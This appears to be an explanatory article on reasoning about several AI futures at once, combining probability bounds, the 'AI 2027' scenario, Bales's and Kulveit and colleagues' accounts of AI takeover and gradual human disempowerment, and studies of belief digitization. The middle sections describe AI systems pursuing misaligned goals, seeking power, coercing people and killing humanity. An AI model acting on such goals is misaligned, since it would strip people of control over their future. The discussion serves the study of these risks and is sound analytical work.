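# How people and planners reason about several possible AI futures at once

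## What it means to consider several AI futures at once

Considering several AI futures at once means keeping in mind more than one account of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to the world, and judging how likely each is and how they relate to each other. AI could make people much richer and healthier, leave humanity unable to control its own future, do both, or do neither. Forecasters, companies, governments and ordinary people all reason about these possibilities, often without saying whether they think one rules out the others. The subject draws on probability theory, the psychology of judgement, and scenario planning, in which planners write out several possible futures and test their decisions against them.

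Being unsure which of two things will happen is different from expecting both. Suppose one forecaster believes that AI will bring either large benefits or a loss of human control, but not both, and gives each a 50% chance. A second forecaster believes that AI will bring both or neither, also with a 50% chance of each. If asked about benefits and loss of control separately, both forecasters would answer 50% to each question, although each rules out every future the other considers possible.

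### Outcomes, scenarios and possible worlds

An outcome is a single feature of a future. Two outcomes will serve as a running example. "Large benefits" means that AI brings most people big gains in health, income or knowledge. "Human disempowerment" means that humanity lastingly loses the ability to steer its own future. This could happen through extinction, but people could also lose that ability and still live in comfort.

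A scenario describes a possible course of events, which may include several outcomes. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over the work of improving AI and, within about a year, surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. China steals the company's model, the US government steps in, and the AI systems develop goals that differ from those of humans. In *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail. Even so, the team considered some of the details unlikely. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AI systems.

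Philosophers use the idea of a possible world to state precisely how outcomes relate to whole futures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* describes a possible world as a complete specification of the features that matter to the question at hand. A claim such as "AI brings large benefits" corresponds to the set of worlds in which it is true, and two claims are both true in the worlds where their sets overlap. Claims are mutually exclusive if no two of them are true in the same world, and exhaustive if at least one of them is true in every world. A list of claims with both properties is a partition, so exactly one claim on it is true in each world.

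### Four relations between futures

Some futures are mutually exclusive. Late in *AI 2027*, a committee votes on whether to keep racing against China or slow down, and the story splits into two endings, at most one of which can happen. The forecasting website Metaculus has multiple-choice questions for topics where exactly one option will occur, such as the winner of a presidential election, and it accepts a forecast only if the percentages sum to 100. If two outcomes could both happen, a forecaster would answer a separate yes-or-no question about each, and the two percentages would not need to sum to 100.

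Other outcomes are compatible, meaning they can occur together. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, argues that a deeper understanding of the world gives individuals and small groups more power both to improve it and to damage it, often through the same techniques. On that view, new cures and engineered plagues could both appear in the same decade. But compatibility requires only that at least one possible world contains both outcomes, and that world may be very improbable.

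Outcomes can also follow one another. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, robots build more robots and industry grows rapidly in 2028. In 2030 the AI systems, which by then control nearly everything, kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. Someone assessing that world in 2029 would have recorded a boom. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which humans gradually lose influence, allows for a different order, in which this decline could last a long time before a sudden revolution interrupts it. A possible world is a whole history, so it can include both early prosperity and later ruin, and a forecast of either needs a date or a duration. Before giving a number, the forecaster has to decide whether a two-year boom counts as "large benefits".

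Finally, one development can be good for some people and bad for others. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "nightmare" in which about 10 million people, 7 million of them in Silicon Valley, break away from the rest of society. They would enjoy economic growth of as much as 50% while everyone else fell behind, according to Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post that accompanied the scenario, describes a milder version. It predicts that even if developers succeed in giving AI the goals they intend, power will by default gather in the hands of a double-digit number of technology magnates and US officials, which it calls "technofeudalism", while humanity begins to settle space. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of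 272 experts, includes "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" as a risk category, so it treats benefits as part of a harm when they are shared unfairly. A forecast of "large benefits" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who receives them. The running example specifies most people, which rules out the future Amodei described.

### What two probabilities leave open

Suppose that someone gives large benefits from AI a 60% chance and human disempowerment a 30% chance, figures chosen only for illustration. If the two outcomes exclude each other, the chance of neither is 100% minus the sum of their probabilities, or 10%. If both can happen, calculating the chance of neither also requires the joint probability, which is the chance that both occur.

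The two original figures do not determine it, but they do limit it. Write P(B) for the probability of benefits and P(D) for that of disempowerment, and picture 100 equally likely worlds, 60 with benefits and 30 with disempowerment. The worlds with both cannot outnumber the 30 with disempowerment, so the joint probability is at most 30%. For the lower limit, add 60 and 30, which counts every world with both outcomes twice. If the total exceeded 100, the excess would have to consist of such double-counted worlds. Here the total is only 90, so there may be no overlap at all. In general:

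max(0, P(B) + P(D) − 1) ≤ P(B and D) ≤ min(P(B), P(D))

Mueller and Pearl (2019), in *Fréchet Inequalities*, trace the rule to the 1850s. The logician Augustus De Morgan observed that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, then some must have both. George Boole published a proof of the two limits in 1854, and in 1935 Maurice Fréchet showed that nobody can narrow them without knowing more than the separate probabilities. *The Frechet Probability Bounds* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explains the limits because its writer found them unintuitive and could not find a good explanation online. De Morgan's overlap would appear in the AI example if disempowerment stood at 50%, because benefits and disempowerment would then have to coincide in at least 10 of the 100 worlds. Anyone who gave those two figures while treating the outcomes as mutually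 exclusive would be contradicting themselves.

If we also assume that the outcomes are independent, meaning that learning about one would not change the probability of the other, we can find the exact joint probability by multiplying the two figures: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, or 18%. But independence is a claim about the world and needs an argument to support it. Once we know the joint probability, we can find the probabilities of the other three combinations by subtraction. Exactly one of the four combinations must occur, so each row below sums to 100%.

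| Assumption about the overlap | Benefits only | Both | Disempowerment only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcomes never coincide | 60% | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| The outcomes are independent | 42% | 18% | 12% | 28% |
| Joint probability of 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Disempowerment always comes with benefits | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% |

Every row is consistent with the original 60% and 30%, but the chance of neither outcome ranges from 10% to 40%, and the chance of disempowerment without any large benefit ranges from 0% to 30%. When the joint probability exceeds 25%, as in the last row, "neither" replaces "benefits only" as the most likely combination.

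The third row is the one to keep. Its 20% is slightly above the 18% that independence would give, so in this example the two outcomes occur together slightly more often than they would by chance. Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another occurs, show this link. Disempowerment occurs in 20 of the 60 worlds with large benefits, or one in three, and in 10 of the 40 without them, or one in four. In Metaculus's conditional pair format, forecasters estimate the probability of one event given the outcome of another. Many people may find it easier to answer "how likely is disempowerment if AI also brings large benefits?" than to estimate a joint probability directly. Their answer can then be converted to a joint probability, since one third of 60% is 20%.

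Nielsen argues that the same body of knowledge provides both powers. This is a reason to expect a link of this kind, though only a loose one, because the argument concerns the power to do harm and not whether anyone will do it. But an AI that killed most people early on would cut the benefits short, which counts against the link.

### The most likely future

The most likely future is the single possibility with the highest probability. In the third row, that is "benefits only", at 40%. Someone who predicts it is making the best available guess but still has a 60% chance of being wrong. That 60% consists of a 30% chance that neither outcome occurs and a 30% chance of disempowerment, with or without benefits.

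Readers easily lose sight of this, as coverage of *AI 2027* shows. Several newspapers reported 2027 as a confident prediction for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do what humans can across the board. A note that the AI Futures Project team added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was their modal, or most likely, year. Their medians, the dates by which they saw an even chance of it arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. A year can be likelier than any other single year even if arrival in some later year is far more likely overall. The team wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* partly to correct the newspaper reports.

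A scenario built from the most likely step at each point can leave out events that will probably happen at some point. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that if a dramatic event has a 3% chance each month, a writer who always picks the likelier option will never include one. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over five years is about 84%. The path with no such events is still the most likely single sequence of months, with a probability of about 16%.

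Which future is most likely also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. If someone splits "benefits only" into a version with mass unemployment and one without, at 20% each, "neither" becomes the most likely future at 30%, even though their beliefs haven't changed.

### "Are you an optimist or a pessimist about AI?"

Asked this question at a conference in July 2023, Amodei guessed that things would go really well, with a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong (Oreskovic, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, 2023). In September 2025, when asked for a "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe, Amodei said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). This was a remark on a conference stage, not a worked-out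 forecast, but the two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed result or for AI that turns out not to matter much. The divided society that Amodei described in Davos four months later doesn't clearly fit either outcome.

Someone who holds the 40-20-10-30 view has the same trouble. The chance that AI goes well is 60% if every world with large benefits counts, and 40% if disempowerment disqualifies a world. The chance that it goes badly is 30% if every world with disempowerment counts, and 10% if large benefits make up for the loss of control. So two people with identical forecasts could call themselves an optimist and a pessimist. They would disagree about how much self-rule is worth, which more evidence about AI would not settle. The word "doom" is also ambiguous. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls it a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe,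 and lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction beside Amodei's 25% for things going very badly.

The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" also fit many people badly. Amodei, whose warnings are among the best known in the industry, says he is the real optimist, and told Fortune (2025) about his father, who died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within a few years. Vice's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence* calls the split between optimists and pessimists misleading, since those most worried about AI also believe that a superintelligence with the right goals could be hugely good for the world. That correction is fair, but it describes people who expect one of two extreme outcomes and leaves out people who expect some of each.

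*Are you an AI pessimist or optimist*, from the newsletter Nonzero, offered three pairs of futures, one dark and one bright in each, and asked readers to pick the likelier of each pair or mark both as "vanishingly unlikely". One reader wanted an option for outcomes that are not mutually exclusive. A reply on Nonzero pointed out that the test did not need one, because one future can still be likelier than the other when both can happen. If A alone has a 10% chance, B alone 20%, and both together 50%, then B is likelier than A, by 70% to 60%. A reader with those estimates would pick B, even though they thought the most likely outcome was that both would happen.

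## How large benefits and human disempowerment could occur together

Whether large benefits and human disempowerment can occur together depends on what kind of power people lose. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes several losses that "disempowerment" can refer to.

### What people would lose

Bales distinguishes power over someone, which is the ability to make them do things they would not otherwise do, from power to do something, which is the capacity to act. A good basketball coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and it helps their careers, so the coach does not disempower them. Bales uses "domination" to mean AI systems holding power over people illegitimately. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example to get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement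 means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

There is plenty of room for large benefits under disenfranchisement, but little under incapacitation. Disenfranchisement is also the closest match for human disempowerment as the term is used in this subject. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they care a little about people, or because humans had weapons that could survive a first strike, so taking Earth would not be worth the risk. Some readers would refuse to call this disempowerment, since people could still create a good society. Bales leaves the matter partly open, arguing that it is hard to decide what to call such a future without first deciding how bad it is.

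The loss must also last. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never have a realistic way to recover it. A government that lets AI systems run its tax office, but could bring back human staff within a year, has only delegated a task. Bales mentions a stranger case, in which AI systems control people for a while, then become so capable that they have nothing to gain from it and leave people to themselves. That period would be terrible, but it would not be lasting human disempowerment.

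### What must hold for AI power to disempower people

Bales assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems will gain great power and will not care about human flourishing, and asks whether humans would then lose power. If power means domination, one side's gain is the other's loss, because nobody can dominate without someone being dominated. But several parties can gain the capacity to act at the same time. When a researcher cures cancer and becomes rich, for example, the patients gain too. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power concerns this capacity, because money, energy and computing help with almost any goal. Concluding from that argument that humans must lose power therefore switches from one meaning of "power" to the other.

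AI systems might seek control over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. For this to happen, the systems would have to be strong enough to control people, yet weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone". Force would also have to serve the systems better than trade. An AI system that hired people instead might leave them better able to live as they wished.

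AI systems could also disempower people without controlling anyone, by taking resources that people need. This is most likely if their goals are vast and have no stopping point. For example, a system that has to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, could find a use for any resource, whereas one that has to advise on a single stock trade within the next minute needs very little.

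Bales ends with ten claims on which the case rests:

- **Goals:** some AI systems pursue goals; some of those goals are large in scale; humans cannot shape them well enough to protect human flourishing; and the goals give the systems a reason to seek power.
- **Ability:** these systems are much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, outnumber them, and receive a lot of power from humans voluntarily.
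- **Circumstances:** the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than cooperation, and AI systems gain power in settings where others lose by it.

Disempowerment does not require all ten claims to be true, but its most radical forms depend on the strongest versions of them, and Bales considers the existing arguments for those versions speculative. These versions also leave the least room for benefits. An AI system with insatiable goals would leave people with almost nothing, whereas one with limited goals or a little concern for humans might leave them with a great deal. Evidence for an insatiable AI would therefore make disempowerment more likely and reduce the share of disempowerment scenarios in which most people also do well.

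### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to human disempowerment that doesn't require any AI system to seize power. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. These figures are good evidence that the economy depends on people, but they don't show that it serves people *because* it depends on them, which the rest of the argument requires.

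**AI replaces human labour and judgement.** Firms that keep humans in charge would lose to firms that do not, and an AI system can be copied while a worker takes years to train. As people come to expect automation, they also have less reason to invest in human skills. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to others, but AI may be able to do the new tasks as well. This step is a forecast based on incentives. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) supports one part of the forecast: organisations that replace junior staff save money immediately but weaken the process that produces experts. Its evidence comes from software development, where AI output still depended heavily on human checking. The paper extends the point to whole institutions by argument.

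The benefits come from growing output. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a case in which people stay wealthy or become wealthier, through owning capital or receiving government payments, while their share of economic influence shrinks. Crime might fall and public services improve. Growth could even hide the loss of influence, because the usual statistics would look excellent. A culture can also flourish while losing influence. The paper's comparison is with many Indigenous peoples of North America, who have used modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and spread knowledge more widely, although their cultures are now marginal within the states around them. But the prosperity might not last for people who live on wages. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

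**Firms and states depend less on people.** A government that lives on taxes from AI profits needs productive citizens less. If machines do the work of police and soldiers, it also has less reason to fear that people will refuse its orders. The best evidence comes from "rentier states", which draw much of their revenue from sources such as oil and can act more independently of their citizens. But these states still need human soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that every harmful system in history has relied on people in some way, so no past case shows what happens when that reliance ends.

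**Institutions respond less to people, and cannot correct one another.** Companies already use their wealth to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If voters responded to job losses by having the state share out the profits from AI, people would come to depend on the state for their income when it no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues give good examples of one institution corrupting another, but they only argue, and do not show, that this would happen everywhere and in the same direction.

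The last step, from weak influence to permanent loss, has the least evidence. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become hard to afford, although entertainment might be cheap and plentiful. The authors think this could plausibly end in extinction. In the running example, a world with relative disempowerment has both outcomes if the loss is permanent. Absolute disempowerment could follow, so the same world could have large benefits in one decade and hunger in a later one.

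*How to Count AIs* (2026), a study of legal liability for AI agents, briefly counters that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can tax AI income and pass it on to people who lose their jobs. Such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, who may work less if taxed. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people can keep the vote but lose much of their influence if politicians rely on AI systems to decide what to propose, how to write it and what existing law means. They also doubt that people can protect themselves through the state without becoming more dependent on it. The dispute is partly about timing, since votes have the most influence while governments still need their citizens. The argument in *How to Count AIs* is therefore much stronger if voters act early.

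### Backlash instead of a smooth decline

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences raises a different objection to the argument in *Why do we need social singularity* (August 2026). In Jedlička's reading, the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make the problem worse, and people hardly react as they lose their jobs and influence. Jedlička finds this implausible because disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI, and the workers at risk this time are often skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise.

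Jedlička expects society to divide. People whose jobs or companions depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", while those who have lost work or independence could turn against it. The effects would also differ by region. The European Union's tradition of worker protection might soften the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party could control deployment tightly, so Jedlička thinks a single "global and permanent" loss of influence is unlikely. The expectation of powerful AI could also cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to what they think is coming become strong enough to redirect AI development. People who believe a prediction of disempowerment could therefore act on it and prevent the outcome.

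Jedlička's critique is more persuasive about how events would unfold than about how they would end. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička concedes, and a failed revolt can strengthen the order it was meant to overthrow. Kulveit and colleagues did consider unrest, and argued that automated surveillance and policing could stop it early. They also addressed regional differences, arguing that if some countries give up AI's economic gains to protect human influence, the strongest economies may end up in the countries where people have the least power. Jedlička's historical cases are meant as aids to thought and cannot settle which side would win.

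The critique is a reason to somewhat lower the joint probability of large benefits and disempowerment, but it doesn't show by how much or which other combination should become more likely. A backlash that halted AI could lead to neither outcome, one that won redistribution and political safeguards could lead to benefits without disempowerment, and a war could destroy both prosperity and self-rule.

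### Amodei's two essays

Amodei has written at length about both the benefits and the dangers of powerful AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes what the world might look like five to ten years after powerful AI arrives "if everything goes right", with most diseases defeated and billions of people out of poverty. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) discusses the dangers, including AI systems that act against humans, misuse of AI by terrorists and dictators, and job losses.

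The second essay presents the two as alternatives. It describes the first essay's world as a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed" and ends with a choice between building that society and succumbing to "slavery and destruction". This matches Amodei's two-way split of 75% and 25% from September 2025. But the chapter on the economy puts growth of 10–20% a year in the same world as the possible loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Amodei's reasoning there is much like that of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that democracy depends on the economy needing the population as a whole, and that if this need disappears, ordinary citizens could lose their influence to a few very rich people. A later chapter discusses what could still go wrong if humanity had dealt with all the earlier risks and begun to enjoy the benefits. One possibility is that AI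 systems tell people what to do and say at every moment, giving them a good life without freedom.

Rule by a few rich people would leave most people powerless, but it is not quite human disempowerment. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" only for worlds in which no human process steers civilisation, and even a dictator's whims would count as a human process.

The essay about benefits contains a closer match. Amodei expects that in the long run AI will become so cheap and capable that the present economic system stops making sense. One replacement he suggests is an economy in which AI systems give humans huge amounts of resources for whatever the systems judge worth rewarding, with that judgement "ultimately derived from human values". If people could not change the rules of such an economy, it would be very close to relative disempowerment. Amodei offers it as one speculative idea among several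 and warns that all of them have problems. He also sees no strong reason for AI to favour democracy and peace in the way that it favours health. Amodei frames the good and bad futures as rivals, but both essays include futures in which people become richer and lose power.

### Whether benefits can outlast human control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would reject most of these mixed futures because, in their view, nobody would survive to enjoy the cures and the wealth. An AI system could kill people without hating them. Bales quotes a 2008 line of Yudkowsky's that people are "made out of atoms" that the AI could use for something else. If the AI's goals have no limit, any land, energy or matter left to humans is something it can't use to pursue those goals.

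If this is right, large benefits and disempowerment cannot occur together after extinction, but they can before it, as the boom in the race ending of *AI 2027* illustrates. Large benefits could even follow the loss of control, if the AI systems already had the upper hand but were not yet ready to act. Disempowerment would rule out large benefits altogether only if people died before those benefits arrived.

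That gives a tighter upper limit on the joint probability. Worlds with early extinction count towards disempowerment but cannot count towards both, so:

P(B and D) ≤ P(D) − P(early extinction)

If a forecaster puts disempowerment at 30% and early extinction at 25%, the probability of large benefits and disempowerment occurring together can be at most 5%. To keep the running example's joint probability of 20%, the forecaster can give early extinction at most 10%. Bales doubts that AI systems will have goals as insatiable as Yudkowsky's argument requires, and anyone who shares that doubt can assign more probability to futures with both outcomes.

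Another objection is that people could prosper after losing control, but not for long. Benefits that depend on someone else's goodwill can stop. Today, a government that lets its people starve loses workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but a system that needed none of these would lose nothing, and people, having lost control, could not force it to change. Bales similarly argues that many important decisions now rest with people who want humanity to survive, and that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard against extinction. Owning shares or land might not help either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

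On this view, large benefits and human disempowerment can coexist for a while but not indefinitely, and the length of that period matters a great deal. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 50% chance in 2024 that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. Critch placed most of that probability in the 2030s, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050, which would leave at most twenty years of overlap. The overlap could last longer if the danger were slower. For example, if there were a 2% chance each year after people lost control that the benefits would end for good, they would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years, a 36% chance of lasting fifty, and a 13% chance of lasting a century. Under those assumptions, forecasters should give very different joint probabilities for 2050 and 2150.

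The argument shows that benefits without human control would be insecure, but they could still last. AI systems might have stable goals that include human welfare, or humans might keep enough weapons to deter an attack, as in Bales's picture of a flourishing Earth. Neither Bales nor Kulveit and colleagues rule out such arrangements, so they do not show that lasting benefits require human control.

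Finally, some people might accept the loss of control. Humans have often governed badly, and on this view, how well people's lives go matters most. If AI systems could end disease and poverty and keep the peace better than any human government, insisting on human rule would mean letting people suffer for the sake of a principle. Bales observes that it matters who loses power, since a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. If AI systems had moral status and vastly outnumbered humans, it might even be just for them to have the larger say. But Bales adds that this would not make it wise to create such a world.

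Here benefits and disempowerment can coexist for as long as the arrangement holds. The disagreement is mainly about how good that outcome would be. Kulveit and colleagues would see an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it chose. They compare people in one extreme version to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

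The strongest case for handing over control may not involve disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If people let AI systems run most of the economy but could still change the systems' aims or take the work back, they would not have permanently lost their influence. That world would belong under "benefits only" as long as taking the work back remained realistic.

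## Why people reason from a single best guess

Many predictions about AI depend on an earlier judgement that is itself uncertain. For example, whether AI will cause mass job loss depends partly on how fast it progresses. People can usually say that they are unsure about the speed, but experiments on other topics suggest that when they go on to predict what follows, many of them reason as if their best guess were a fact. The psychologist Samuel Johnson and colleagues call this belief digitization, because people treat a belief they hold with 60% confidence as certain, much as a computer stores each bit as either a one or a zero.

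### The full calculation and the shortcut

Suppose someone gives slow AI progress a 60% chance and fast progress a 40% chance, with no third possibility. They put the chance of mass job loss at 10% if progress is slow and 70% if it is fast. (All four figures are invented.) The correct method is to multiply the chance of job loss in each future by the chance of that future, and then add the results. Writing P(job loss | slow) for the probability of job loss given slow progress:

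P(job loss) = P(job loss | slow) × P(slow) + P(job loss | fast) × P(fast)
= 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.34

The answer is 34%. Statisticians call this the law of total probability, and it works for any number of futures that form a partition:

P(result) = the sum, over all futures, of P(result | future) × P(future)

The shortcut is to assume that progress will be slow, because that is more likely, and answer 10%. But out of 100 equally likely worlds, 34 have mass job loss, and progress is fast in 28 of those. The shortcut leaves out fast progress, which accounts for most of the chance of mass job loss. If fast progress made job loss certain, the shortcut would still give 10%, but the full answer would be 46%.

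The error equals the chance of the neglected future times the difference it would make. Here that is 40% of 60 percentage points, or 24 points. The shortcut does little harm when the neglected future is very unlikely, or when both futures would lead to much the same result. The shortcut also makes people overreact to news. If new evidence reversed the odds, so that fast progress became 60% likely, the full answer would rise from 34% to 46%, while the shortcut's would jump from 10% to 70%.

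### Whose drawing is it?

In 1994, Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross found that people reason from a single best guess when they cannot classify something with certainty. *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015) describes the task. Participants looked at drawings by several children and then heard about a new triangle. Three of the five triangles they had seen were by one child, Bob, so nearly everyone said that Bob had probably drawn the new one, with about 60% confidence. When they predicted its colour, they relied on the colours in Bob's drawings and ignored the 40% chance that another child had drawn it.

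Early studies found that changing the less likely category made no detectable difference to people's predictions, but a study can miss a real difference. Murphy and Ross, in *Uncertainty in Category-Based Induction*, therefore introduced a method that shows from each answer whether someone used one category or several. Murphy, Chen and Ross, in *Reasoning with uncertain categories*, give an example involving two children, Federico and Cyrus. Federico has drawn seven squares, four in one colour and three in another, and Cyrus has drawn four squares. Anyone who thinks only of Federico will predict the first colour for a new square, but counting Cyrus's squares as well makes the second colour more likely. In a 2010 experiment with problems like this, only 30% of answers took both children into account. Of the 47 participants, 22 consistently relied on one child and 7 consistently used both.

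### Snails in a lake

In eight studies of how people reason about causes, reported in *Belief digitization* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2020), participants acknowledged that the less plausible of two hypotheses might be true, then ignored it when making predictions. This suggests that the habit isn't limited to categories, where people may be used to settling on one answer because an animal is either a rabbit or a skunk. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Cognition as Sense-Making* (2017), details six studies from an earlier version of the paper.

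In the first of the six experiments, participants read about a lake that had lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. One kind of snail could have caused both losses, or two other kinds could have caused one each. Most people preferred the single cause. They also read that each explanation "usually" or "occasionally" comes with a growth of bacteria. They then estimated the chance that this lake had the bacteria. If people weigh both explanations, changing "occasionally" to "usually" for the less likely one should raise their estimates somewhat.

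The other studies changed how participants learned which cause was more likely. The table shows participants' average estimates, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) in brackets. Each effect size is the difference from the "occasionally under both" column divided by the spread of participants' answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| How participants judged the causes | Sample | "Occasionally" under both | "Usually" under the likelier cause only | "Usually" under the less likely cause only |
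|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between one cause and two | 78 | 51% | 72% (0.99) | 49% (−0.10) |
| Chose between two causes with some evidence missing | 50 | 53% | 60% (0.35) | 53% (−0.02) |
| Rated the chances of one cause and two | 72 | 60% | 71% (0.50) | 59% (−0.04) |
| Read how common each cause was in such lakes | 73 | 54% | 67% (0.54) | 56% (0.08) |
| Read each cause's chance in this lake | 91 | 66% | 71% (0.24) | 61% (−0.23) |
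| Read the same, with "usually" and "occasionally" given as numbers | 72 | 34% | 65% (1.30) | 48% (0.53) |

The samples include only people who consistently rated the same explanation as likelier (78 of 112 in the first study). But Johnson and colleagues report similar results when they included everyone who passed the attention checks.

In the first five studies, what would happen under the less likely cause made almost no difference to participants' estimates. The third is especially striking because participants had just given that cause a 34% chance on average. By their own ratings, their estimates should have risen by about five points, but they fell by one.

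A five-point effect is hard to detect when people's answers vary as widely as they did here, so the third study alone is weak evidence. When Johnson and colleagues compared each person's estimates with the correct rule, the data were only 1.4 times more likely if people departed from the rule than if they followed it. The same comparison in the fifth study gave a ratio of 786. The case for digitization depends on the fifth study's result and on the repeated pattern.

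Another difficulty is that people seem to have read "occasionally" very loosely. In the fifth study, they put the chance of bacteria at 66% even when both causes produced it only occasionally. When the sixth study defined the words as about 20% and 80% of the time, people did take the less likely cause into account. Their estimates rose by 14 points, where the correct rule gives about 21. Johnson suggests that people may need exact numbers to do this, or may only need a large gap between the two chances.

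### Predicting share prices

*Belief Digitization in Economic Prediction* (Johnson and Hill, 2017) provides some evidence on why people reason from a single best guess. Participants read, for example, that a foreign government was considering higher public spending, and that the US stock market was "likely" or "unlikely" to go up if it did. They read a similar statement about a spending cut, which seemed less probable than an increase.

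Changing "unlikely" to "likely" for the more probable policy raised the estimated chance of a market rise from 29% to 73%. The same change for the less probable policy raised the estimate only from 29% to 30%, although it should have reached about 38% given participants' other answers. An experiment on the shares of single companies gave nearly the same result. The gap between 29% and 73% is larger than the one in the sixth snail study, but it was not enough to make people consider both policies. This suggests that the exact numbers in the snail study led people to consider both possibilities there. The two experiments had 63 and 55 people in the final analysis.

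Participants in those experiments gave the less probable policy a chance of only 17% or 18%, so ignoring it did not make their predictions much less accurate. In a later experiment with 91 people, Johnson and Hill told participants that its chance was 30% and asked them to predict the value of a share index in three months. People predicted a rise of 0.33% when both policies were bad for the market, and 0.37% when the less probable policy was good for it. The correct figure in the second case was about 1.75%.

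One could object that people asked for a future price may reasonably give the most likely one, which depends mostly on the more probable policy. Johnson and Hill reply that everyone would have had to read the question that way for the effect to be so completely absent. The objection also doesn't apply to their first two experiments, which asked for a probability. Investing experience made no difference (the correlation was 0.02), but the participants were members of the public recruited online, so this is weak evidence about professional investors.

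Johnson and colleagues suggest that people who give a possibility a 30% chance may then ignore it because they have a limited ability to imagine what would happen in several hypothetical worlds. People can easily say that there is a 65% chance of rain. But to judge whether the roads will be slippery, they have to imagine a wet day and a dry day and combine them, and they may imagine only the wet one. The two possibilities in these studies were mutually exclusive, so treating compatible possibilities as if only one could happen is a separate mistake.

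### Why the leading possibility feels so likely

How likely an outcome feels can depend on how likely its strongest competitor is, even when the outcome's own probability stays the same. In *The Alternative-Outcomes Effect*, Windschitl and Wells (1998) asked people to imagine holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle for $200, which gives a 23.9% chance of winning however the other tickets are divided. For half the participants, the other five players held 14, 13, 15, 12 and 13 tickets. For the rest, one player held 52 and the others held 6, 2, 2 and 5.

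Participants who answered in words, on a scale scored from 0 ("impossible") to 10 ("certain"), felt more confident when the other tickets were evenly spread. They averaged 6.1, compared with 5.3 when one rival held 52 tickets (an effect size of 0.42). Since 6.1 is above the scale's midpoint, "as likely as unlikely", people with less than a one-in-four chance felt more likely to win than to lose. Another group answered in percentages, and their averages of about 33% and 31% did not differ significantly.

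Windschitl and Wells conclude that people can add up the competing tickets when they think in numbers, but their intuitive sense of certainty comes mainly from comparing an outcome with its strongest single rival. The raffle alone doesn't establish this difference between words and numbers, because the gap between the two groups' results was not statistically significant. That gap was significant in a second experiment, about drawing one of 2 chocolate-chip cookies from a jar that also held 7 other cookies. People felt more certain of success when the 7 were all different kinds than when they were all oatmeal.

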